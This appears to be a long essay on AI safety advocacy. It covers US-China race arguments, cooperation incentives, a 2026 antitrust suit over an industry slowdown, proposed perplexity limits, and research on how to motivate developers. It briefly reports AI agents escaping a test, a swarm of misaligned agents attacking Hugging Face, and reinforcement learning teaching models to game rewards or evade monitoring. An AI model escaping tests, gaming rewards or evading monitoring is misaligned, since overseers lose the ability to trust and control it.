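Advocates who appeal to national security can reply that rivals exist whether or not anyone mentions them. Any lawmaker considering limits on American companies will ask what China would do, and an advocate with no answer will lose the argument. Governments also act on national security concerns. The US government cited them in October 2022 when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, at a time when few politicians had thought about losing control of AI.

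Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, made the best-known version of this case in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays published in June 2024. He thought AGI was plausible by 2027, with far more capable systems soon afterwards, and that whoever controlled those systems would have a decisive military advantage. He wanted American AI companies to guard their secrets from Chinese spies, and he expected the government to eventually take charge of the work. He also argued for racing on safety grounds, because a country with a lead of a year or two could stop if its AI behaved strangely, while one only a couple of months ahead might feel unable to.

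The model supports him on this point. With an enmity of 0.5, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 40%. Supporters of chip controls want them for much the same reason. But if the other side takes the controls as an attack and enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the chance of disaster returns to 60%. A longer lead reduces the risk only if it grows by a larger proportion than enmity does.

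People who disagree about export controls disagree partly about which will grow faster. Supporters say that denying China the best chips slows its most advanced projects and leaves more time for safety work. Critics answer that the controls push China to develop its own chips and to treat offers of cooperation as tricks. Export controls and negotiation are at least compatible. Amodei wants the United States to keep its controls and negotiate with China about safety, and he welcomed the White House's steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

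China's official reaction to Amodei's earlier proposal for a slowdown was much less friendly. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American control of the most advanced technology. The newspaper might have said this whatever Amodei wrote, but he made the accusation easier to make by combining a call for caution with a plan to keep chips from China.

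A more basic weakness in Aschenbrenner's safety argument is that companies compete with each other as well as with China. If Anthropic's closest competitor is OpenAI, a two-year American lead gives Anthropic no extra time to test its models. The lead helps only if American companies slow down together or the government makes them. Amodei (2026) accepts this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and argues that coordination would let companies do safety work without giving up their commercial position or America's lead.

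An advocate who thinks China matters can therefore say so, but she should also tell the senator how to use the lead. She could say "We are ahead, so we have time to require tests" rather than "We are about to lose". If she thinks the race itself is the main danger, she shouldn't use China as a reason at all.

### Waking up the government

Richard Ngo thinks the mistake begins earlier, with the effort to make powerful people care about AGI. In his 2026 retrospective on AI alignment, he lists four current strategies that he expects to repeat the movement's past errors, including trying to persuade the US government to take AGI much more seriously.

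The AI safety movement's history gives some reason to worry that advocacy can intensify competition, since people from its early circle helped start DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. An official who hears that AI could overpower humanity may conclude either that it needs strict control or that his own country should have it first, and the advocate can't control which.

Ngo also criticises how safety researchers plan for the future. He says that *AI 2040*, a scenario about how governments might bring AI under control, takes an eventual race between the United States and China as its starting point and then looks for ways to make it safer. In his view, this makes racing seem normal and trusting the other country to act sensibly seem naive. *AI 2040* does consider an alternative in which the United States regulates its own companies first. It describes those first steps as achievable and very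 helpful, but raises the concern that race dynamics would make the plan politically impossible and that the plan would be worse at catching secret projects.

One reader objected that mutual trust has a poor record. The United States and the Soviet Union tested enormous bombs and nearly went to war over Cuba before agreeing in 1963 to limit nuclear tests. The reader also pointed out that voluntary restraint can't bind a company that doesn't want to take part, so alerting the government may be one of the few ways to restrain such a company.

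This last objection is hard to answer, because without governments the most careful companies can restrain only themselves. But Ngo's warning bears on what advocates ask governments to do. If advocates tell officials only that AGI is coming soon and will be immensely powerful, officials must decide for themselves how to respond, and national rivalry is the most familiar response. Asking for a law that applies to every American developer gives them an alternative to racing. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts ask whether the race itself is the greatest danger. They think traditional arms control suits AGI badly, and suggest new arrangements such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses.

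### When competitors can cooperate

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield argued that competition between companies could lead them to invest too little in safety, even if they would all prefer that everyone invested more. They listed five conditions that make cooperation more likely: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside.

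In one example, two companies must each decide whether to slow down. If both slow down, each gets 8 points, and if both push on, each gets 3. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 10. Trust is a company's estimate of the chance that the other will slow down. Here even complete trust is not enough to make a company slow down, because if it is certain its rival will do so, it still gets 10 points by pushing on and only 8 by slowing down.

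The table changes one number at a time and keeps the earlier changes:

| Change | Condition | Trust needed before slowing down pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | | No amount is enough |
| Exploiting the other's restraint earns 7, not 10 | Low advantage | 75% |
| Slowing down alone earns 1, not 0 | Low exposure | 67% |
| Both pushing on earns 2, not 3 | Shared downside | 50% |
| Both slowing down earns 9, not 8 | Shared upside | 33% |

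Outside inspectors could raise trust. Penalties could reduce the advantage of breaking an agreement, and customers who reward caution could reduce what a company loses by being careful alone. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield suggested correcting false beliefs about AI development, collaborating on shared research problems, opening companies to more scrutiny and rewarding higher safety standards. Advocates can help with all four without relying on executives to be selfless.

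However, the same five conditions would also help companies fix prices. Two airlines that trust each other, can see each other's fares and would both lose from a price war are well placed to overcharge passengers. Competition law exists partly to stop this kind of cooperation between rivals, and in September 2026 it became a practical problem for AI companies.

### Subscribers sue over a slowdown

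On September 12, 2026, Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. He said that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. Under his three-step plan, each company would give outside evaluators access similar to its employees', companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. He said that some coordination between companies would need government support, including a narrow antitrust waiver for safety conversations.

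Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded favourably the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. As Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers argue that the companies coordinated largely through their leaders' public exchange, and that slower progress will make paid subscriptions worth less. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer says that AI could kill everyone if the companies control safety through private agreements that serve their own interests.

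Four executives praising an idea in public looks like thin evidence of an agreement, but the plaintiffs' legal theory has some support in precedent. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a safety defence from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that it would lead to cheap and dangerous work.

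Companies face less antitrust risk when they share technical warnings. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that a 2014 statement by US regulators allows firms to exchange details of cyber threats, as long as they avoid matters such as prices, output and strategic plans. One AI company can probably tell another how its agents escaped from a test. An agreement that neither will train a larger model before June is much riskier, because it limits what both produce.

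Altman said OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin safety work. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. Lehane and Amodei could both be right about the law, because Lehane was talking about safety discussions, while Amodei also wanted limits on the pace of progress.

Officials disliked the idea of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, gave his personal opinion that companies asking for both new regulations and an exemption set off all his "alarm bells", because regulation can keep out new competitors. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reports that Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules under a waiver.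 Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from regulators. The Chamber is a business lobby and published only a handful of unsigned answers, so they can't be taken as representative of the profession. One expert said industries had long used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another warned that if regulators start weighing safety against competition, they will soon have to weigh every other social goal too. A third thought companies had already shown they couldn't be relied on, and preferred regulation in advance.

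Guidance seems better suited to technical cooperation, since regulators can tell companies what they may discuss without giving them general permission to collude. It is less suited to an agreed limit on progress, which deliberately reduces competition. Elected lawmakers should decide whether to allow such a limit, because subscribers, smaller companies and everyone exposed to the risk also have a stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive, Amodei, proposed slowing down. He may be entirely sincere, but a limit on progress could still protect Anthropic's lead.

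### Rival plans for a limit

President Trump rejected the calls for regulation, but on September 29 he presented a voluntary accord on what he calls "super intelligence". Six technology executives signed it, including Amodei, Musk and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it asks companies to monitor their models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, but the accord is not legally enforceable. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

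On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that companies could base shared limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text after its basic training. Lower scores are better. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he reports that the logarithm of this measure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. He argues that new abilities tend to emerge as the score falls, though nobody can predict which ones. Under his proposal, developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models better.

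Altman and Brockman built on this on November 30 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. For the first threshold, they would focus on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing. They write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control over the future. They also say that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which hurt its competitive position, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. In the terms of Askell and her colleagues, OpenAI was exposed and had little basis for trust.

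Altman and Brockman's essay leaves out most of what would make an agreement binding. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that it gives no starting limit, inspector, penalty or specific role for governments. A few hours earlier, Amodei had published a different plan, which calls for a law letting public agencies or licensed testers block the training or release of a dangerous model. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successor. Meanwhile, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei's plan is stronger because a company can't opt out of a law when a competitor gets ahead, but it needs a Congress and a president willing to enact it.

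Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to the perplexity proposal on December 4 by publishing Anthropic's figures. He praised OpenAI's openness but argued that the measure misses much of a model's capability. After basic training, companies use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This can greatly improve the model's abilities without changing its score on text prediction.

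IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply, gives the comparison. The second column shows the prediction score, known as pretraining loss, and the third shows Anthropic's version of an index that combines many ability tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
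| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was considerably more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could game the measure, and that limiting basic training would push them towards more reinforcement learning. If the rewards are badly designed, reinforcement learning can teach a model to get high scores in ways its developers didn't want. He would combine several checks, including tests of finished models' abilities and of how well they can evade monitoring, outside auditors working inside companies, and a delay before companies use a new model to help build the next one.

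Pachocki had already admitted some of these weaknesses. According to Mint's *Explained*, he acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although its models improved enormously. He still finds the measure useful as one of several. That seems fair, since perplexity could show that basic training has begun to advance quickly again, but a limit that relied on it alone would have missed the progress of those three years.

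The companies also showed each other how close the race is when they published the scores. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman would expect this knowledge to make bitter rivals more reckless, and Pachocki concedes that the scores give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. He published them anyway because he thought the industry urgently needed shared safety measures. Twelve days later Anthropic released its own figures, which is at least a small example of one company responding to another's openness with its own.

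## Which human motives to appeal to, from 2017

An AI company's safety promises depend on its engineers and managers, who can carry them out willingly or look for ways around them. In *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017), Seth Baum argued that people trying to make AI safer had paid too little attention to what developers want. He distinguished extrinsic measures, which constrain developers or offer them incentives whether or not they care about safety, from intrinsic measures, which lead them to want safe and beneficial designs.

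Most earlier work focused on laws, institutional policies and other extrinsic measures. Baum thinks intrinsic measures are at least as important, partly because people's attitude to a rule can decide whether it works. Dog owners generally obey laws requiring them to clean up after their dogs, although the authorities rarely enforce those laws. But some people believe that banning flag burning in the United States would increase it, because burning a flag would become a protest against censorship. Engineers could likewise accept a compulsory safety test as part of doing the job well, or resent it as paperwork from people who have never built a model.

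Baum's suggestions include building social norms among developers, choosing messengers they respect, describing beneficial AI in ways that appeal to them, and stigmatizing harmful designs. Norms matter because an engineer who finds a flaw is usually among colleagues, with no inspector present, and she will probably report it if they all would. She may also listen to a warning from someone who has trained large models but dismiss the same warning from a campaigner. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) traces a similar idea to research on voters in the 1940s, which found that people took their cues mainly from opinion leaders in their own communities.

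Baum had little research on AI developers to draw on, so he used examples from other fields, such as environmental protection. His claim that intrinsic measures matter at least as much as extrinsic ones is therefore his judgment rather than a measured result.

### Constructive and destructive motives

An intrinsic motive can still be a bad one. For example, an engineer may work unpaid all weekend because she wants to beat a rival company. Advocates therefore also have to consider what a motive will lead someone to do after the conversation ends.

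Care for children, pride in good work, curiosity and public duty are usually constructive motives, because they give people some reason to care how AI turns out. Fear, greed, rivalry and desire for power are more often destructive, because people can satisfy them in ways that make a catastrophe more likely, such as racing to build AI first.

The division is rough, because it is sensible to fear a real danger, and curiosity has led many people to make AI more powerful. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, proposed grouping AI experts by whether they develop AI for intellectual reasons or to benefit society. A researcher who only wants to see whether something can be done may not care much whether it is safe. Pride in good work is easier to direct towards safety, since few engineers are proud of work that fails.

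One ethical reason to appeal to constructive motives is honesty. An advocate who talks about protecting people is usually giving her own reason, so she can answer questions about it. If she tells an executive that safety will make him rich, he may ask what he should do when it doesn't, and her argument gives him no reason to keep pursuing safety.

Appeals to fear can also be disrespectful. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* describes ethical objections to campaigners who deliberately frighten people into changing their behaviour. A true warning can be frightening without being manipulative, as when a doctor tells a smoker about lung cancer. But an advocate who exaggerates the danger, or rushes people so that they can't think about it, is manipulating them.

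Appeals also affect who joins. A company that recruits with huge salaries and the chance to win a historic race will attract people who want those things, and those people will choose the next recruits. An advocacy group that recruits through hatred of technology executives has the same problem.

The case against relying on constructive motives is that competition can remove the people who have them. Suppose that half the junior managers at an AI company are unusually careful, and that being careful lowers a manager's chance of promotion by a fifth at each stage. After five promotions, only about a quarter of the remaining managers will be careful, even if nobody has changed her mind. Elections can remove politicians in a similar way. A senator who votes for an unpopular safety law out of duty may lose her seat to someone who promises to repeal it.

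### When payment weakens a sense of duty

Researchers have disagreed about whether adding a reward helps when conscience is not enough. In 1970 the social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying blood donors could backfire because it would weaken their sense of civic duty. The economists Robert Solow and Kenneth Arrow assumed instead that the motives of payment and duty would add up, as Frey and Oberholzer-Gee (1997) recall in *The Cost of Price Incentives*.

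Suppose that doing the right thing costs someone c, that she values it at m for its own sake, and that she receives a payment p. If the motives add up, she acts when m + p > c. If the payment destroys a fraction k of her original motive, which economists call crowding out, she acts only when

(1 − k)m + p > c

Suppose an engineer will do an extra week of testing only if her motivation exceeds 10, and her sense of duty alone gives her 12. She does it unpaid. If any bonus halves her own motivation, a bonus of 3 leaves her with 6 + 3 = 9, so she stops. A bonus of 5 gets her to run the tests again, but her total motivation is then 11, less than the original 12. If the company later cancels the bonus and her sense of duty doesn't recover, she is left with 6.

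Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested the idea in Switzerland in the early 1990s, before a national referendum on where to put nuclear waste. They asked people door to door whether they would accept a waste site in their community. About half said yes, although residents generally thought it could be dangerous and would make their homes less valuable, according to Marginal Revolution's *When are people OK with nuclear waste?* (2013). When the researchers then offered a payment for accepting the same site, acceptance fell from 50.8% to 24.6% in a survey of 305 residents, and from 41.0% to 27.4% in another of 206. Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013) adds that the size of the offer made no difference. The simple model doesn't predict this, since a large enough payment should win people back. Residents may have seen accepting the site as a civic duty, and been unwilling to do it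 for any of the sums offered.

The Swiss residents only said what they would accept, but *A Fine Is a Price*, a 2000 paper by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, reports what people did. They counted late pick-ups at ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks. After the first four weeks, six of the centres began to fine parents who came more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at those centres roughly doubled, and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting apparently came to think of her time as something they could buy.

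Not every incentive has this effect. In some experiments rewards have increased blood donations, the case Titmuss had in mind, and the wider research on crowding out is inconclusive. Unlike the Swiss villagers and Israeli parents, an AI company also has competitors who would gain from its good behaviour, and acting well can cost it so much that goodwill alone isn't enough. The experiments therefore give advocates a reason to design incentives carefully, but not to do without them.

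### Does fear work?

Many advocates worry that talk of extinction makes people stop listening. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 127 articles, covering 248 separate groups and 27,372 people. Each study compared people who had seen a frightening message with people who had not, or who had seen a less frightening one. On a combined measure of attitudes, intentions and behaviour, the frightening messages had a modest average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person who saw such a message would score higher than about 61% of the comparison group.

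Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear backfired. In studies that compared several levels of fear, very frightening messages did no worse than moderately frightening ones. Messages worked better when they told people that they could do something about the danger and that it would help, and when they asked for a single action, such as a vaccination, rather than a lasting change of habits. Stressing people's personal risk changed their intentions and behaviour more than stressing how severe the harm would be.

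By these standards, "AI could kill everyone" is a poor message on its own, because it describes an extreme harm without giving the listener anything to do about it. Asking her to phone her representative about a particular bill before Thursday's vote would fit the evidence better, provided the advocate believes the call could help.

Most of these experiments can't show how many people will act. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, reports that frightening messages generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured behaviour. Its researchers showed people a flipchart about tetanus with or without a frightening message, and the two groups were equally likely to get vaccinated.

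Hope may work better than fear in some settings. *How can we better frame COVID-19 public health messages?* cites a meta-analysis of 93 studies with 21,656 participants, in which messages about preventing disease were more persuasive when they described the benefits of acting rather than the harm of not acting. Nobody knows whether this holds for AI, where the benefit of a successful safety law would be that a disaster doesn't happen.

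### Tests of messages about AI

Critics of the AI safety movement have long argued that warnings about extinction distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. Between February and June 2024, Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025).

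Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to sound like the New York Times. They then asked participants how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how much it would matter. The table gives the average effect of the existential-risk headlines compared with no headlines.

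| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | | +0.12, uncertain |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, uncertain |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | | +0.36, uncertain | +0.07, uncertain |

If the warnings had distracted people, the last three rows would contain mostly negative numbers. Only one row does, and that result did not reappear in the larger third study. The researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Three or four of these would normally look significant by chance even if none were true, so the labels allow for the number tested.

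The experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people care less about current harms, at least right afterwards. The warnings had a small effect, and participants still thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that legislatures and funders could still be distracted even if individual readers are not. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the political version of this charge largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems has held steady or grown alongside talk of extinction. That makes a serious distraction less likely, but it can't show how much attention those problems would have received without that talk.

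Trippenbach and colleagues instead studied what would get people to act. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. Messages about children also performed most consistently, which suggests that their exact wording mattered less.

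Existential risk came fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24, contrary to the abstract's claim that it was the weakest in every demographic group. The method also measures only relative appeal, so a message can come last and still persuade many people.

People who choose a message in a survey also won't necessarily join a campaign. In the researchers' focus groups, people worried a lot about their jobs but rarely thought of this as a political matter. They tended to think it was up to them to retrain.

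Trippenbach and colleagues explain the weak response to extinction partly by terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive and more attached to their existing views. But Tannenbaum and colleagues found no support for three predictions drawn from that theory, although 89 of their 248 studies mentioned death. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that the theory applies to AI. Their other explanation, that people respond more to dangers they can connect with their own lives, fits better with the finding on personal risk.

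They also recommend vivid stories of present harms, such as a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, "regardless of how common they may be". In the same passage they explain that such stories make people think an event is more common than it is. The stories appeal to care for children, which is among the most constructive motives, but an advocate who follows the advice would be relying on a mistake she expects her audience to make. Under Christiano's rule, she should ask how parents would feel if they knew she was doing this. She could avoid the problem by accompanying the story with the best available estimate of how often such things happen.

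The two lead researchers work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI, so they have an interest in finding that mobilisation can work. They hope that anger over chatbots and jobs will lead to safety testing, outside audits and legal liability, which would also reduce catastrophic risk. But they acknowledge that the anger might produce only age limits on chatbots.

Studies from 2026 have mostly measured opinions too. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people who heard Nate Soares of MIRI speak at Harvard. The survey asked how large they thought the risk was, how confident they were and how much priority it deserved. People who choose to attend such a talk are not typical of the public, and a survey of attendees alone can't separate the effect of the talk from the effect of being asked twice. *Does Anthropomorphic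 Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants gave their views before and after reading packets of articles. One packet emphasised severe, large-scale dangers, to check whether a single reading session could change people's views at all.

None of these experiments tested messages on lawmakers or AI executives. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* draws on surveys from 2022 and 2023, but surveys of officials' opinions can't show which arguments would change them. Officials also have to consider how voters, party leaders and donors will react, and executives have to consider investors and competitors, so a message that persuades them in private may have no effect on what they do in their jobs. Advocates can't tell from a public poll which message would persuade a chief executive.

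### Can people keep giving up money and status?

AI safety researchers face the same pressures as executives, and in August 2026 readers of Ngo's essay on pragmatism and pessimization debated how well people can resist them. Jan, the member of the research group ACS who had complained that restraint earns no credit, argued that most people can't keep giving up money and status without harming their judgment.

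Jan argues that people want status, money, power and sex as well as good outcomes, and that these desires affect what they believe. Someone who keeps turning down a well-paid job is more likely to gradually come to believe that the job is harmless, or even useful, than to decide to help kill everyone for the money. He therefore tentatively prefers changing what the movement rewards.

John, another commenter, thought this missed what was at stake. He said he could very likely earn ten times as much by helping to make AI more capable, but he wanted to stay alive much more than he wanted a few million dollars. He agreed that Jan had described most people correctly. To protect himself, he made a habit of noticing when he felt drawn to status and telling himself that it was a trap. He thought people could teach this skill in principle, but in practice they seemed to have to learn it the hard way.

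Jan doubted that resistance was always healthy. He thought some people resist by letting the fear of catastrophe overrule all their other desires, and compared them to people who avoid sex because they are afraid of hell. He considered this a poor state of mind for original research. If he is right, the fear that keeps someone out of a harmful job can also make her worse at the work she does instead.

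In the discussion of *What just happened?*, Ngo agreed with most of Jan's claims but said he was writing mainly for people who were close to being able to do what John described. He expected communities that give people credit for not taking harmful steps to achieve more in the long run, even if they stay small. He also admitted that he was recommending sacrifice when he already had money and prestige from OpenAI, and that this should make readers more sceptical of his advice.

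Giving credit for restraint is difficult because anyone can claim to have had a dangerous idea and kept quiet. One reader suggested that researchers publish a cryptographic hash, a short code that reveals nothing about a text but can later prove that its author had already written it. They would release the text once others had made the same discovery. Another commenter had considered this and decided that it would take too much work to show that an idea was any good. A third proposed penalising harmful acts through people's reputations instead, much as governments tax pollution. Such penalties seem more practical, because a published method or a released model leaves evidence.

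John's evidence is mostly about himself, and Jan's is about one research group and the people he knows. Still, John's own account supports Jan's view on policy for the whole movement, because a movement with thousands of members can't depend on a skill that few of them have. But somebody has to design the better incentives, and funders, managers and board members also want money and status. At least some of them would need to resist those motives before anyone else could benefit from their rules.

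### When self-interest and conscience work together

Rewards are least likely to weaken a sense of duty when they remove a penalty for acting on it. If careful managers at the imaginary AI company had the same chance of promotion as everyone else, they would still make up half of those at the top after five rounds, without anyone having paid them to care. A law that requires every developer to run the same tests removes a similar penalty for companies, since testing no longer puts a careful one at a disadvantage to its rivals.

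Public concern can also give a politician a selfish reason to do what she thinks is right. Parents who demand safer AI are acting out of care for their children, and a senator who wants their votes will pay attention. But they will reward her only for what they ask for. If they ask for age limits on chatbots, an advocate who also wants tests for catastrophic risks has to persuade the parents that those tests matter too.

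Self-interest undermines conscience when it turns a duty into something people can buy their way out of. A company that earns $10 million a day from a new model might treat a $1 million fine for skipping a safety test as the price of releasing it a week early. Its engineers, who had thought the test essential, would learn that management considered it optional. A rule that forbids release until the company passes the test sets no such price.

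Moral conviction can also do damage by getting in the way of a reasonable bargain. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes researchers who analysed 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024 and found that AI was as much a moral issue as vaccines and genetically modified food. In their surveys of Americans, most opponents of AI said they would not change their minds even if it proved safe and beneficial. People with such firm convictions may be hard for the industry to buy off, but they may also reject the kind of agreement many safety advocates want, which would allow AI development to continue under strict safeguards.

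An advocate speaking to an executive can give both moral and commercial reasons if she gives the moral ones first. She can say that he should delay a dangerous release because it might kill people, and then show him how to keep his investors while he does. If she begins with the investors, he may conclude that the delay is a business decision and reverse it when the figures change. The executive, in turn, should make sure that an engineer who holds up a release for good reason still gets her annual bonus. A special reward for raising the alarm would be riskier, because her colleagues might wonder whether she had found a flaw or wanted the money.

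## Working with and inside AI companies, 2015 to 2026

An engineer can delay a dangerous release only if she works for the company planning it. Partly for that reason, many people who feared advanced AI took jobs at AI companies, and a few founded their own. They expected somebody to build powerful AI whatever they did, and wanted the builders to include people who were worried about it.

### How safety researchers became builders

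OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Its charter later promised that if a safety-conscious project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the company's charitable obligations, wants OpenAI to explain this unusual promise. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant in 2017, hoping to influence it, and Paul Christiano began to lead OpenAI's alignment research that year.

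Christiano had an intellectual reason to work there. Researchers at MIRI thought that making AGI safe would require a much deeper understanding of intelligence. Christiano thought that companies might build AGI from ordinary neural networks without learning anything fundamentally new. He called this "prosaic AGI". If so, safety researchers should study the kind of system that companies were already training. Richard Ngo is very critical of what followed, but he thinks this prediction has proved correct.

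At OpenAI, Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Safety researchers saw this as a step towards supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. But RLHF also turns a program that only continues text into one that follows instructions, which customers will pay for.

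In *What just happened?*, Ngo lists several projects that had both a safety argument and a commercial use.

| Project | Safety argument | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Researchers needed a model able to discuss human values | The models behind OpenAI's first products |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | Human feedback was a first step towards supervising stronger AI | Its methods went into ChatGPT |
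| WebGPT (OpenAI) | A model that could look things up would be more honest | ChatGPT took over much of its code |
| Gopher and Sparrow (DeepMind) | Language models were a safer route to AGI, and good safety research needed large ones | Sparrow's methods helped with Gemini |
| Anthropic's first assistant | Researchers needed a capable assistant to make helpful, honest and harmless | It was a predecessor of Claude |

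The researchers disagreed about scaling. Dario Amodei led the scaling of GPT-3 to 10,000 graphics processors. Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* says that Christiano also favoured aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who did support it, moved to DeepMind and persuaded his new colleagues that they were falling behind. DeepMind had paid little attention to language models until then, so Irving's move helped bring a second company into the race.

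Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. PBS notes that the company has presented itself as the more responsible developer ever since. In *The Singularity Paradox*, the commentator Alberto describes the industry as a chain of companies, each created to stop an earlier one from winning. He exaggerates how neat the chain is, but each new company gave the others another competitor to worry about.

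### Ngo's charge

Safety researchers planned to advance alignment faster than capabilities, meaning what AI systems are able to do. Ngo charges that they did the reverse, greatly speeding up the technology they were trying to make safe, while "alignment research" came to include nearly anything that made a model more useful.

He concludes from this that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't have great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account. He does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world, because that would require a large-scale prediction he doesn't trust himself to make.

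Much of the historical argument depends on how important RLHF was. Christiano has argued that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it only to imitate good conversations. In reply, Ngo cites OpenAI's InstructGPT results, in which raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to those of a 175-billion-parameter model trained to imitate good examples. Beth Barnes, another researcher, pointed out that the smaller model may have learned to please those particular raters. Even so, the other model was more than 100 times larger, and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind has said that a real chatbot needed RLHF.

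This is good evidence that safety researchers helped make a much better product, but it can't show how long others would have taken to find the same method. Ngo rejects the claim in Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* that only OpenAI could have produced large language models, since computing power was getting cheaper for everybody. The acceleration might therefore have been a few months or a few years.

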